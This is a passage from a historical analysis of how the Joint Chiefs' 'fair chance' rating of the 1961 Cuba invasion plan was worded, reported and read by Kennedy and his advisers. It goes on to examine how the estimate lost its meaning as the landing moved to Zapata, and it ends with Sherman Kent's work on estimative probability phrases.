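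These explanations came from men whose reputations had suffered, and they fit the later meetings better than the February assessment. Bates and Rosenbloom write that the Chiefs would have thought it impertinent to offer opinions unless specifically asked. But Kennedy had ordered this review, and on 27 January the Chiefs had told McNamara, unasked, that the CIA's plan did not assure success. Deference may explain why they did not recommend dropping the plan, but it explains the missing odds less well, since they did judge the plan's overall chances, in words rather than numbers.

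A wish for agreement among the services is a plausible reason for using "fair" instead of a percentage, but this is conjecture. Five officers with quite different private estimates could all sign a paper that called a plan's chances "fair", whereas they would have had to argue about a percentage. The Chiefs did bargain over wording in other papers. In August 1960 General White's colleagues toned down his language about the danger of losing Laos to communism. In May 1961 he wanted a memorandum to Kennedy to call a view the Chiefs' "unequivocal opinion", and General Decker, the head of the Army, got this changed to "considered judgment". Poole records no such dispute over "fair". In his account, Wheeler had chosen the word before the Chiefs met to consider the assessment.

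Habit probably played some part too. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* cites American military manuals from 1997 to 2009 under which planners are to find the course of action with the best chance of success, but not necessarily to state that chance. If the custom was as strong in 1961, an assessment without a percentage would have looked normal to the people who handled it. Still, the officers had no general objection to numbers. At the end of February, Lieutenant Colonel B. W. Tarwater, the Air Force member of the team that inspected the brigade, put the odds against a surprise air strike at about 85 to 15, and the Chiefs told McNamara that the team's evaluations were generally valid.

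Tarwater was judging whether Castro's agents would notice the force moving to its base in Nicaragua, which was close to an ordinary military question. Gray's odds depended on whether Cubans would rise against their government. In Annex B, the officers had named popular support as a reason they could not assure success. They did not say that this was also why they left out a figure, but that is the most natural reading of the text. A percentage for ultimate success would have committed the Joint Staff to a forecast of Cuban politics.

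The officers could have avoided this by giving the odds in two parts. If they had believed that the plan had a 70 percent chance with a large uprising after the landing and almost none without one, an overall chance of 30 percent would have implied about a 43 percent chance of an uprising. A reader who was certain that Cubans would revolt would have raised the overall figure to 70 percent, and one who gave a revolt only a 10 percent chance would have cut it to 7 percent. The officers would have had to judge only the plan's chances with and without an uprising, and people who knew more about Cuba could have estimated how likely an uprising was. Poole's account gives no sign that Gray or Wheeler considered this.

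## How Kennedy and his advisers read the assessment

The CIA wanted the Joint Chiefs' review partly to help get a decision from the new president. On 25 January 1961 the officers running the Cuba project agreed that Lemnitzer should name someone to receive a full briefing, so that the Defense Department would be better informed at later meetings with Kennedy. Two days later they met Dulles and agreed to press for a decision by 10 February and to "abet that decision" by briefing the Chiefs' representatives. The Office of the Historian's *Chronology of Bay of Pigs operation* (1961), a log the CIA drew up within days of the defeat, records both agreements.

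The planners aimed to land on 5 March. The Chiefs had noted in the assessment that loading the ships required a decision 21 days ahead, which meant 12 February, nine days after the date of the paper.

### From the Chiefs to the White House

The assessment went first to McNamara. In a handwritten note, as the State Department describes it, he let the Chiefs send the paper to the CIA and discuss the project there in light of it, but he gave no opinion of the odds. Lemnitzer sent it to Dulles on 6 February. The CIA's officers logged it as the Chiefs' "favorable evaluation" of the plan, "including a number of suggestions". The Chiefs had called only the prospects of initial success favorable, and some of their reservations were much more serious than suggestions. The officers compiled the log after the invasion had failed, when they had good reason to stress that the military had supported them.

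Kennedy wrote to Bundy on 4 February to ask whether the advisers had settled their sharp differences over the operation, and he asked again two days later, according to the National Security Archive. He wanted to be told if State, Defense and the CIA still disagreed.

On 7 February, officials from three agencies and the White House met to discuss the CIA's plan and the Chiefs' evaluation. Thomas Mann, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, recorded that nobody questioned the soundness of the plan itself, though people raised "a number of questions". They asked whether the force could get from the landing site to the mountains, how likely a popular uprising was, how the invasion would affect the United States' position abroad, and whether American forces would have to intervene to ensure success.

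A plan could hardly be sound if nobody knew whether Cubans would rise or whether it would work without American troops, so Mann probably meant that the officials accepted the military side of the plan and argued about the rest. The Chiefs' paper is the most likely reason, since it was the only outside military review they had, although the Chiefs had applied the words "basically sound" only to the scheme for securing the beachhead. Mann's testimony is worth more than the CIA's log because he opposed the plan and had no motive to exaggerate how readily people accepted the military case. According to the log itself, he urged the others to go slowly at a meeting that day with Adolf Berle, an adviser on Latin America.

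The meeting ended without a recommendation. Richard Goodwin, a White House aide, told the group that the president expected anyone with an unresolved disagreement to come to his office and argue it in front of him.

Kennedy may never have read the assessment. The Chiefs addressed it to McNamara and proposed sending copies only to the CIA. The State Department's editors published the text from a copy in Kennedy's national security files, but that copy is filed with the papers on the Taylor group's report, so it may have reached the White House only during the group's investigation. Bundy or Goodwin could have shown him another copy earlier. His only documented contact with the assessment is a summary he heard from Bissell, the plan's chief sponsor, on the afternoon of 8 February.

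### What Bissell told the president

On the day of the meeting Bundy sent Kennedy a note on where the departments stood. Defense and the CIA, he wrote, "now feel quite enthusiastic about the invasion from Guatemala". They thought that at worst the invaders would get into the mountains, and at best there might be a full-fledged civil war in which the United States could back Castro's opponents openly. The State Department took "a much cooler view", mainly because it expected grave political consequences at the United Nations and in Latin America. Bundy and Goodwin both thought there should be no invasion without careful diplomatic soundings first.

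By writing "now", Bundy implied that Defense had changed its mind. Eleven days earlier the department had told Kennedy that no course of action then authorized would bring Castro down, and McNamara and Lemnitzer had agreed that the CIA's plan was not a good one. The Chiefs wrote their assessment in between. The change was partly real, because the CIA's full briefing had removed the Joint Staff's early fear that the exiles would be penned into a small perimeter in the mountains. But the assessment called the supply arrangements "marginal at best", which an officer who was quite enthusiastic would hardly have written. Bundy also did not specify whether by "Defense" he meant McNamara, the Chiefs or the officials who had spoken for the Pentagon the day before.

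Kennedy had asked twice about differences among his advisers, and Bundy's note gave him an incomplete answer. It reported that the State Department disagreed with Defense and the CIA, but not that the Chiefs and the CIA also differed. On 30 January, Drain noted in *Memorandum for the record* that the CIA's planners had called the likelihood of the invaders holding on until a provisional government could arrive "very high". Four days later, the Chiefs gave much the same outcome a "fair chance". Bundy hid this difference from Kennedy by describing the two as equally enthusiastic.

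Bissell reported at the meeting that the Chiefs gave the plan a fair chance of success. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Bundy's memorandum of the conversation, success meant that the brigade would survive, keep its foothold and win over more and more Cubans. If that failed, the men were expected to break through to the Escambray mountains and continue as guerrillas. It is unclear whether Bissell gave this definition at the meeting or Bundy added it when he wrote the memorandum.

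The definition set a lower standard than the "ultimate success" in the Chiefs' last conclusion. It was closer to Annex B, where "fair chance" meant a chance of holding on and sparking uprisings. But Bissell (or Bundy) left out the provisional government and replaced uprisings across the island with growing support. A few hundred local recruits might have met that requirement.

By the lower standard of surviving and gathering support, "fair" may even have been reasonable. Suppose that Gray's private odds of 30 percent were for overthrowing Castro, and that a brigade that survived and gathered support would then have had a 50 percent chance of overthrowing him. The chance of surviving and gathering support would have been 60 percent. Nobody in 1961 made this calculation, and the 50 percent is invented for illustration. But a listener who took Bissell's report to mean that the brigade had decent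 odds of holding on would not have been contradicting Gray's figure, because the two sets of odds were for different outcomes.

Bissell's omissions were more serious. The National Security Archive's summary of what he said leaves out two of the Chiefs' warnings, that the beachhead would eventually fall without an uprising or reinforcements and that they knew the exiles' fighting quality only from hearsay. On 8 February, the same day Kennedy heard the estimate, Dulles and several of his officers met the Chiefs to go over the assessment and agreed to let a military team inspect the brigade, which would check part of the estimate's basis.

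People also expected "success" to lead to different outcomes. In Bundy's note the best case was a civil war with open American backing, which Kennedy wanted to avoid. After the State Department's representatives warned of the damage in Latin America, Kennedy pressed for alternatives to a full-fledged invasion supported by American planes, ships and supplies. He asked whether such a force could not be "landed gradually and quietly" and make its first major attacks from the mountains, as a Cuban force within Cuba. He authorized a small junta of exile leaders to give the brigade a political purpose, but he did not approve the landing.

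In this account, Kennedy responded to the plan's politics and visibility but did not ask how good a chance the Joint Chiefs meant by "fair".

### The retreat to the mountains

Kennedy seems to have paid more attention to Bissell's worst case than to his odds. According to the State Department's summary of the documents, he focused on the brigade's option of fading into the Escambray and joining the guerrillas there, which made the proposal more palatable to him. The next day, Admiral Robert Dennison, who commanded American forces in the Atlantic, asked him whether the Navy should prepare to rescue the brigade if things went wrong. Kennedy said definitely not, because the force would fade into the hinterland. Dennison was recalling this exchange in his published testimony to the Taylor group that spring, after the brigade had been defeated and his ships had picked up survivors. But Kennedy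 asked about the same retreat again at the end of March, and the Taylor group found that this option had greatly influenced him and his senior officials.

A copy of the operation plan released by the National Archives provides that, if the brigade could not hold the Trinidad area, its commander would order it into the Escambray mountains to continue resistance, supplied by air. The Chiefs had also endorsed this fallback, in firmer language than they used for holding the beachhead. They wrote that if the force had to retreat to the mountains, it "will not have completely failed in its mission".

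Being able to retreat in this way lowers the chance of success needed to justify acting. If success brings a gain *G* and failure a loss *L*, both compared with doing nothing, acting is worthwhile when the probability of success is above *L*/(*G* + *L*), the decision threshold. For illustration, if the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, and a 30 percent chance is too low. If the loss is only a fifth of the gain, the threshold falls to about 17 percent, and a 30 percent chance is enough. Kennedy had been told that a beaten brigade would turn into a guerrilla movement, which would still be a smaller success. A leader who believed this might accept a chance he would otherwise refuse, whatever he thought "fair" meant.

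It is uncertain whether the retreat would have worked, even at Trinidad. A beaten force would have had to break contact with a much larger army and reach the hills, and most of the later recruits had no guerrilla training. The force would also have needed a base to fall back on, so Gray's officers wanted the existing guerrillas to stay out of the beachhead. The retreat that reassured Kennedy therefore depended on the CIA accepting this correction from the Chiefs.

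The guerrillas were also in trouble. Between 8 and 16 February, a resistance leader named Lino Fernández took a squad into Yaguajay, a district on the north coast of the same province, and marked out a camp for an airdrop of supplies. Peasants began to join. The airdrop never came, and 16,000 troops and police surrounded the camp and captured Fernández and 500 of his men, according to the National Security Archive. Militia had intercepted another drop, meant for the Escambray, on 13 February. Yaguajay is outside the Escambray, and the brigade would have been better armed than Fernández's recruits, but his defeat showed what could happen to guerrillas in central Cuba while Washington was assuming that, at worst, the brigade could fight as guerrillas.

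### How the advisers weighed it

McNamara left the least evidence of how he read the assessment. Written records show his doubts on 28 January and his permission to send the assessment on, but in the accounts of 7 and 8 February, the State Department raises the objections. Nothing he wrote that month shows whether the assessment had satisfied him or he thought it was no longer his place to object once the Chiefs had given their view.

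Bundy's note of 8 February is the best contemporary evidence that someone close to Kennedy thought the military was in favor. Yet Bundy did not treat this as a reason to go ahead at once. Ten days later he sent the president two opposing papers, one by Bissell and one by Mann, with a covering note that the Amark Foundation reproduces in part: "Since I think you lean toward Mann's view, I have put Bissell on top." Bundy preferred to begin with a trade embargo, let opposition inside Cuba build for several months and then launch what he called "Bissell's battalion", when "the color of civil war would be quite a bit stronger". He was arguing about timing and appearances, and his plan assumed that the battalion would be of some use when it landed.

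Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, objected to the plan on different grounds. In *Memorandum From the Presidentʼs Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy*, dated 11 February, he told the president that there was "great pressure within the government in favor of a drastic decision". He granted that there was a plausible argument for it if one looked only at Cuba, where Castro was consolidating his forces and the armed exiles were growing impatient. But he warned that people would blame the United States however well it hid its role, that protests would spread through Latin America and beyond, and that the new administration would lose the goodwill it had begun to attract. This is a strong case against the invasion, but it applies even if the landing succeeds, so it did not challenge the Joint Chiefs' estimate of the chances of success.

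Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's special counsel and speechwriter, took no part in the February meetings, so he could report only what Kennedy said later. In his book *Kennedy* (1965), he wrote that the president had thought he was approving a plan under which exiles who lost the beachhead could take up guerrilla war in the mountains. Sorensen was loyal to Kennedy and wrote after his death, and his account reflects better on Kennedy by suggesting that his experts misled him rather than that he gambled. However, the documents of February 1961 support Sorensen's account on this point.

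Bissell's own wording became stronger. In a paper for Kennedy that the State Department dates to 17 February, he argued that this was the last opportunity to bring Castro down without open American intervention or a full embargo. He also warned that disbanded exiles would be angry and would talk to the press. The brigade, he wrote, "has a good chance of overthrowing" Castro, as quoted by the Amark Foundation. Nine days earlier he had reported the Chiefs' estimate of a fair chance of surviving and attracting support. Bissell was entitled to give his own opinion, but a reader who remembered the Chiefs' estimate could easily have confused the two and concluded that the experts rated the chance of overthrowing Castro as good.

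### Whether Kennedy thought the odds were good

Documents from 1961 show that Kennedy heard the words "fair chance" together with a modest definition of success, and that his national security adviser told him the Pentagon was enthusiastic. There is no evidence in them that he took "fair" to mean good odds, and in the accounts of the February meetings he never puts a probability on the plan or comments on the word. Gray spoke of a misunderstanding years later, but he was describing the reactions of people above him. The claim that Kennedy found the phrase encouraging is an inference from the ordinary meaning of the words and from the invasion that followed.

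Kennedy's next steps count somewhat against the idea that Bissell's report persuaded him the plan was likely to succeed. At a meeting that the Amark Foundation dates to 17 February and the State Department to the 18th, he said he favored something more moderate, such as mass infiltration, and urged his advisers to examine every alternative. He made no decision, and the landing planned for 5 March was delayed by a month. The CIA had anticipated this. On 9 February its officers had briefed Bundy on ways of infiltrating the exiles by air and sea, and he had told them to expect a delay.

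Kennedy may instead have taken the assessment to mean that the military side was good enough and in competent hands, and then concentrated on what he felt able to judge, which was how American the operation would look. This reading fits the evidence better. Mann's record of 7 February supports it, since the officials there argued over uprisings and diplomacy but not over whether the plan was sound. On this view, the word "fair" did harm because it ended questions about the military plan, and whether Kennedy took it to mean 30 percent or 60 would matter little. This reading is also an inference, but it explains why a president who disliked the plan kept changing its visible features. It is also consistent with his finally asking one of the Chiefs, Admiral Burke, for the odds in March.

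Dulles later said there had been no misunderstanding. He claimed that Kennedy had been promised only a "good fighting chance, and no more". Dulles had lost his post after the invasion and had every reason to deny overselling the plan. His claim fits fairly well with what Bissell reported on 8 February, but much less well with Bissell's paper of 17 February, which described a good chance of overthrowing Castro. That is more than a fighting chance. Dulles's phrase is also no clearer than the Chiefs' "fair chance", because a fighting chance is usually slim but worth a struggle, while "good" suggests something closer to even odds.

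In the first days after the invasion, Kennedy was troubled mostly by his own mistake. Chester Bowles, the under secretary of state, attended the cabinet meeting of 20 April and recorded that the president was "really quite shattered" because he had found for the first time that his judgment was mistaken. His complaints about the military come from friends and aides who published them after his death. In *A Thousand Days* (1965), Schlesinger reports him saying that he would overrule an adviser on the minimum wage without hesitation, but that one always assumes soldiers and intelligence officers have "some secret skill not available to ordinary mortals". In *Conversations with Kennedy* (1975), the journalist Benjamin Bradlee reports that Kennedy meant to advise his successor to watch the generals, and not to suppose that their opinions on military matters were worth anything just because they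 were military men.

Both remarks are later testimony, and when Kennedy made them he was also thinking of what the Chiefs had told him in March and April about a different landing. He complains of having deferred to people because of their profession, a mistake he could also have made if the assessment had given a percentage. He does not complain in either remark that the word "fair" had misled him.

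## What became of the estimate when the plan changed

The February assessment applied to a landing at Trinidad, with a full day of bombing beforehand and mountains behind the beach. Over the next ten weeks, Kennedy and the planners moved the landing to a site without mountains behind it and changed the hour and the air strikes. The Joint Chiefs commented on some of these changes but never gave the finished plan an overall rating.

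### The odds against surprise

Three officers from the Joint Staff inspected the brigade in Guatemala from 24 to 27 February. The State Department's historians describe the officers' findings on equipment, training and morale as generally positive. The team thought the men could be ready to fight by 1 April, although its logistics specialist found the supply preparations inadequate.

The officers were much less optimistic about surprise. They put the odds against achieving it at about 85 to 15 because too many people could see the activity at Retalhuleu in Guatemala and at Puerto Cabezas, the Nicaraguan port from which the bombers and ships would leave. According to the air evaluation, as described in the Taylor group's narrative published by the State Department, the attack would fail without surprise. Even one surviving Cuban plane with heavy machine guns might destroy most or all of the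 invasion fleet.

Together, these two statements put a ceiling on the plan's chances. The overall probability of success is

P(success) = 0.15 × P(success with surprise) + 0.85 × P(success without surprise).

If the attack is certain to fail without surprise, the second term is zero. Even a plan certain to work with surprise would then have a 15 percent chance of success, and a plan with a 60 percent chance of working with surprise would have a 9 percent chance overall.

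The Chiefs forwarded the inspection report to McNamara on 10 March and drew a more optimistic conclusion. They expected initial success because the invaders would "retain the initiative until the location of the landing is determined". They said ultimate success would depend on how far the landing prompted Castro's opponents elsewhere in Cuba to act. In the passage the Taylor group quotes, they did not repeat the "fair chance" or replace it.

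The Chiefs may have meant that Castro would not know the day or the beach, even if he knew, as readers of the *New York Times* did, that an invasion was coming. The inspectors were worried about the bombers, which had to catch his aircraft on the ground. If he heard about the preparations and dispersed or hid the aircraft, the landing might still surprise him, but the ships would come under air attack. The covering memorandum answers the concern about the beach but not the one about the aircraft.

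The air evaluators may also have been exaggerating for effect when they wrote that the attack would fail. If it had even a 10 percent chance of success without surprise and a 60 percent chance with it, its overall chance would be 17.5 percent, which is slightly above the ceiling but still hard to call fair.

Gray's private estimate of 30 percent was about three weeks older than the inspectors' odds, and the two are difficult to combine. If Gray had assumed surprise, the overall chance was 30 percent of the inspectors' 15 percent, or 4.5 percent. If he had already allowed for losing surprise, the plan would have needed at least an 18 percent chance of success without surprise to reach 30 percent overall, and the air evaluation ruled that out. He may instead have thought surprise much more likely than the inspectors later did, in which case his figure was out of date by 10 March. Nothing in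 the Taylor group's narrative suggests that anyone revised the February rating to reflect the new odds.

The brigade did achieve some surprise. The Taylor group found that Castro's forces were "tactically surprised" on 17 April, and Bissell called the surprise complete in *An Analysis of the Cuban Operation*, his January 1962 reply to the CIA's inspector general. One outcome cannot show whether 15 percent was a sensible estimate. The warning about aircraft held up better. No more than two of Castro's planes appeared over the main beach at any one time that day, but one of them sank the freighter carrying ten days' reserve supplies, after all the troops at that beach had landed. The evaluators had overstated how much of the force a few aircraft could sink, but they were right about how much damage those aircraft could do to its chances.

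### A quieter landing

On 11 March, the day after the Chiefs forwarded the report, Kennedy and the National Security Council met to consider the plan. Bissell recommended Trinidad, but he had already cut from the plan any bombing before the day of the landing, so this was no longer quite the plan the Chiefs had rated.

Kennedy was willing to go ahead but would not endorse anything so "spectacular". He asked for a quiet landing, preferably at night, that would not look like a Second World War amphibious assault. Bundy (1961), in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 31*, recorded that the president expected to support the exiles' return to Cuba, but that the best possible plan "has not yet been presented". Kennedy wanted new proposals promptly. Bissell had told him that it would be "infeasible to hold all these forces together beyond early April", and disbanding the brigade would look like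 giving up on removing Castro.

Colonel Hawkins's paramilitary staff had studied the Cuban coast for four months before settling on Trinidad, but they had only about three days to find a replacement. In his record of the operation, which the CIA has since released, Hawkins wrote that they could only sketch each plan on a map and prepare brief notes. The State Department wanted the brigade to seize an airfield that could handle B-26 bombers, so that any air attacks would seem to come from inside Cuba. Trinidad's airstrip could take transport planes but not B-26s. The staff concluded that the only suitable strips the exiles could hope to capture and hold were two on the eastern Zapata Peninsula, next to the Bay of Pigs.

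CIA planners briefed Gray's working group on three possible landings late on the morning of 14 March, and the Chiefs approved the group's evaluation the next day. They told McNamara that Zapata was the most feasible of the three and the most likely to achieve the objective, but that none was as good as the Trinidad plan. In February they had said that ultimate success would depend on popular support, and they now warned that "inaccessibility of the area may limit the support anticipated from the Cuban populace".

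| | Trinidad plan, as the Chiefs rated it | Zapata plan, as submitted to Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Local population | A town of 18,000, thought to sympathize with the guerrillas | Sparsely populated swampland |
| Refuge | The Escambray mountains, next to the beachhead | Swamp, with the Escambray far to the east |
| Landing | From first light | At night |
| First air strike | 15 bombers against all military airfields, the day before | 8 bombers against three airfields, two days before |
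| The Chiefs' opinion | "Fair chance of ultimate success" | Feasible, but less likely to succeed than Trinidad |

The Chiefs ranked Zapata below Trinidad but did not say how much lower its chances were. If Trinidad had a 30 percent chance of success, a chance of either 25 percent or 5 percent for Zapata would fit what they wrote. The word "feasible" adds little, because a feasible plan can still be likely to fail.

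The Taylor group concluded that some senior civilians, including McNamara, also seem to have overlooked that the Chiefs ranked Trinidad above Zapata. Their oversight is easier to understand because Kennedy had already rejected Trinidad. Zapata ranked first among the plans still under discussion, and a busy reader could take that as a recommendation.

Kennedy also heard a different comparison from Bissell, the plan's sponsor. On 15 March Kennedy had asked for changes so that the ships could be gone by dawn. Bissell came back the next day with a revised landing, which he considered, on balance, more advantageous than Trinidad. The ships would leave before dawn with part of their cargo still aboard. Bundy was impressed too. In a passage that the Amark Foundation reproduces, he credited the CIA with "a remarkable job of reframing the landing plan", which was now quiet and plausibly Cuban. Bundy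 was praising how the landing would look, which had improved. Kennedy told the planners to proceed but reserved the right to cancel up to 24 hours before the landing.

The quieter landing, like the remoteness of the site, made an uprising less likely. On 11 March the planners had hoped that the scale of the assault and the invaders' evident skill would demoralize Castro's militia, cause defections and set off a rebellion. A small force landing in a swamp at night would impress far fewer people. Kennedy still favored a quieter landing on 4 April, when he said he would prefer to send the men in groups of 200 to 250 and build up from there. Hawkins answered that groups that small could not defend themselves and that Castro would eliminate them one by one. Gray recorded this exchange in notes that appear in a State Department collection.

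### The missing retreat

The change of site also removed the fallback that had made the plan more acceptable to Kennedy in February. On 29 March he asked whether a defeated brigade could still escape into the countryside and fight as guerrillas. According to the State Department's summary, Bissell replied that if the landing failed, the entire force would have to be withdrawn.

This answer should have raised the chance of success that Kennedy required, since a failed landing would now have worse consequences. A 30 percent chance that might have been enough with a retreat to the mountains could be far too low without one. The Chiefs had also just told McNamara that the chance of success had fallen.

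Yet when Kennedy approved the landing on 16 April, senior officials still expected the brigade to turn to guerrilla warfare and reinforce the resistance if it lost its beachhead, according to the Taylor group's reconstruction of their thinking. Even after the defeat, McNamara told the group that if the brigade had held its ground but no uprising had followed, the men would have split up and moved into the Escambray (his answer is in the group's memorandum for the record). A CIA article on the inspector general's investigation attributes a similar idea to the planners, who assumed that the brigade could leave by sea and that parts of it might reach the "not-too-distant" Escambray.

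It is unclear how these men reconciled this with Bissell's answer of 29 March. Some may not have heard it. Others may have taken the retreat for granted, since it had been part of every discussion in February, without asking whether it still applied to the new site.

Zapata had a retreat plan of sorts. In Nicaragua, shortly before the brigade sailed, its commander, his deputy and his operations officer discussed with their American advisers how the men might withdraw into the swamps and then either fight on or leave in small groups. But the three Cubans refused to consider evacuation and said that they would win or go down in defeat. A CIA memorandum of 31 May, which the State Department published with the Taylor group's papers, describes these talks. It also records an agreement to tell nobody below the battalion commanders before the landing that guerrilla fighting was possible, to avoid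 defeatist talk.

The Zapata swamp was a poor base in any case. In June the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate listed the parts of Cuba that might support guerrillas and estimated that the Escambray could sustain 2,000. The list did not include Zapata, which guerrillas had seldom used because it was hard to get out of, especially in the rainy season. The directorate was considering where Castro's supporters might hide after his overthrow, so it had no reason to make the brigade's prospects look worse.

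### A quarter of the Cuban people

On 16 March, the day Bissell presented the revised landing, Hawkins's staff finally put a number on popular support. It estimated that 25 percent of the Cuban people would actively support a well-armed force that secured a foothold, and that at most 20 percent would oppose it. It expected most of the "remaining 65%" to stay neutral until they could see who was winning. The National Archives released the estimate together with the CIA's *Trinidad (Concept of Operation)*.

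These figures add up to 110 percent in the digitized text. The remainder should be 55 percent, so there is either a typing error from 1961 or a text-recognition error from the scan. The staff probably meant 25 percent, because the Taylor group gives the same figure, so the error is more likely to be in one of the other two numbers.

The 25 percent is a share of the population rather than a probability. It could be accurate even if the invasion had almost no chance, since people who favor an invasion may have no weapons, no leaders and no way to reach the beach. The staff did not define "active support." They expected the number of people actively resisting Castro, then 2,500 to 3,000, to grow at least tenfold after a landing. A tenfold increase would mean 25,000 to 30,000 people, or less than half of one percent of a population of about seven million. The staff allowed for a larger increase,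 but a quarter of the population would be about 1.75 million people.

The estimate also assumed a successful landing. In February the Joint Staff had expected the beachhead to fall without an uprising or reinforcements, and Hawkins's staff now predicted broad support if the beachhead held. The beachhead's survival and popular support therefore depended on each other. Such a plan can work if early success attracts volunteers who make further success possible, but the brigade would have to survive alone long enough to attract them. At a briefing on 3 April, the CIA said that more than 25 percent of Cubans opposed Castro but that many would probably wait to see which side was winning.

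The staff made bolder predictions too, expecting 35 to 40 percent of Castro's army to join the invaders and the rest not to fight. They thought the air force would probably defect en masse and that no more than 5,000 to 8,000 militiamen would fight to the end. They based these views on agents' reports, interviews with people who had recently left Cuba, and the militia's poor showing against guerrillas in the Escambray. But exiles and agents were more likely than other Cubans to hate the regime and to know people who did, and the militia had eventually beaten the Escambray guerrillas by cutting off their food.

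In his reply to the inspector general, Bissell quoted Kirkpatrick's charge that the CIA had failed "to appraise the chances of success realistically". Material that Kirkpatrick collected shows that as early as August 1960, CIA officers prepared a briefing for the Joint Chiefs that described any large paramilitary operation as "dependent upon widespread guerrilla resistance throughout the area". Bissell conceded that the appraisal might have been faulty and that the CIA might have underestimated the militia's morale and the skill of Castro's commanders. But he maintained that the intelligence on Castro's regime and its opponents was essentially accurate, and that the invasion never tested whether Cubans would support it.

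Hawkins made the same argument in more detail in the CIA record. He wrote that nobody could expect a revolt within two or three days, and that the planners had not told their agents in Cuba the time or place of the landing for fear of leaks. About forty civilians near one beach volunteered to help, and one agent reported that 2,500 men had asked him for arms. This is a fair objection to treating the defeat as proof that Cubans would not have risen, but it gives less support to the 25 percent figure. Castro arrested some 30,000 people as soon as the invasion began, which Hawkins took as evidence that he feared a revolt. The arrests were also a way of preventing one, and the staff's estimate did not allow for them. Schlesinger's judgment has held up better. In a memorandum to Kennedy on 5 April, he called the evidence that a landing would trigger uprisings and defections "inconclusive".

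### The cable from Nicaragua

The last evaluation to reach Kennedy was the most confident. Hawkins went to Puerto Cabezas for the brigade's final briefing, and on 13 April Washington asked his opinion of the men's quality and readiness. He cabled back that the past few days had made him more confident that they could achieve "not only initial combat missions but also the ultimate objective" of overthrowing Castro. The brigade's officers were also very confident, and he added, "I share their confidence." The State Department's historians judged that the cable largely removed Kennedy's lingering doubts.

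Hawkins was well placed to judge the brigade. He was an experienced Marine who had watched the men himself, and their fighting over the next week largely confirmed his judgment. But when asked about the brigade, he also predicted the fall of Castro, which depended mostly on whether Cubans would revolt, and he could not learn that from anything he saw in a Nicaraguan port. The Joint Chiefs had distinguished, however imperfectly, between initial and ultimate success, while Hawkins expressed equal confidence in both. He had also designed the operation, and he was writing days before the landing, after months of work toward it.

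The cable did supply newer information about the brigade, which had grown much larger between the Joint Staff's inspection in February and the invasion. Kirkpatrick gives its strength as 826 on 10 March, 973 on 22 March and 1,390 on 6 April, so about 40 percent of the men had joined since the Chiefs forwarded the inspection report. A new assessment was useful, but it came from the operation's chief military planner rather than from officers with no stake in the operation.

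### Fewer bombers, and then none

Hawkins had warned on 4 January that the planners would be "courting disaster" unless they destroyed or neutralized Castro's air force before the ships made their final run to the beach. He recommended abandoning the operation if policy did not allow adequate air support. Under his preferred plan, all fifteen bombers would attack every military airfield in Cuba at dawn on the day before the landing. They would attack again at dusk and at first light on the day of the landing, wherever enemy aircraft could still fly.

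The State Department opposed strikes on this scale because the planes could not plausibly have come from Cuba. Hawkins, Bissell and Barnes therefore devised a cover story. Two days before the landing, a few bombers in Cuban markings would attack three airfields, and an exile pilot would land in Miami and pose as a defector from Castro's air force. According to Hawkins's account in the CIA record, Bissell limited the strike to six aircraft because he thought the State Department would reject using more planes than defectors could plausibly have flown. Hawkins got the number raised to eight.

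The Chiefs disliked this early strike, which they thought would be indecisive and might alert Castro. Bissell said on 6 April that the CIA would rather make one all-out attack on the morning of the landing. The planners kept the early strike for its political advantages and relied mainly on the second one, at dawn on 17 April, to destroy Castro's remaining aircraft.

Gray's working group could produce a new estimate quickly when asked. In mid-March it had given a Trinidad landing without the air strikes and the parachute drop only a "small chance". The Chiefs discussed the Zapata plan as a body four more times after 15 March, but they did not review the final version, which reached them on 15 April, the day the bombing began.

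Pilots returning from that first strike reported heavy damage, saying they had destroyed 75 to 80 percent of the aircraft at one airfield. Photographs later confirmed only five aircraft destroyed, with an unknown number damaged. Hawkins estimated that Castro had no more than fifteen to eighteen operable fighters and bombers before the strike, so even by the lower count the attack had helped, though it left enough planes to threaten the ships.

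Kennedy formally approved the landing at about midday on 16 April. At about 9:30 that evening Bundy telephoned General Charles Cabell, Dulles's deputy, and told him that the dawn strikes must wait until the planes could fly from the captured airstrip. Cabell and Bissell went to see Rusk and warned him of the danger to the ships. Rusk concluded that the strikes were important but not vital. He offered to let them put their case to the president by telephone, but they saw no point. The order reached Nicaragua when the pilots were already in their cockpits. At 4:30 in the morning Cabell went to Rusk's home and asked Kennedy by telephone for American air cover for the ships, and Kennedy refused.

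The Joint Chiefs learned of the cancellation only later that morning. McNamara told the Taylor group that they had considered the original plan "marginal" but worth carrying out, and that they still thought its chances marginal after all the modifications they knew about. He was speaking for them after the defeat, and he misdated their first review to January. If he was right, the Chiefs used the same word for the Trinidad landing and a landing they had ranked below it.

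Bissell later argued that nobody could tell how badly the CIA had misjudged the odds, because the plan it appraised had included the dawn strike. He had an interest in saying so, since it shifted attention from the CIA's judgment to decisions made elsewhere in Washington. He also admitted that the strike might not have destroyed Castro's air force and that the invasion might have failed even with control of the air. But his point applies more strongly to the February assessment, which concerned a different beach as well as different air strikes. The defeat at the Bay of Pigs is therefore weak evidence about whether the Trinidad plan had a 30 percent chance or a fair chance of success.

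## What research shows about odds given in words and in numbers

Sherman Kent, whose board doubted in January 1961 that Cubans were eager to revolt, had seen readers misunderstand a probability phrase ten years earlier. In March 1951 the CIA's Board of National Estimates, on which he sat, called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what odds the board had in mind. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was jolted, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

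Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him the same question. Their odds of an attack ranged from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. This makes it easier to believe that five Joint Chiefs could sign "fair chance" without sharing an estimate. In 1951, however, the State Department had taken Kent's odds to be lower than he meant, whereas Gray believed that his readers had taken his to be higher.

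### Kent's fixed vocabulary

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to give each expression a fixed meaning. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to them, but gave up because intelligence evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands: almost certain (about 93 percent), probable (75), chances about even (50), probably not (30) and almost certainly not (7). Each band had a margin of 5 to 12 points. Gray's private figure of 30 percent matches the figure for "probably not".

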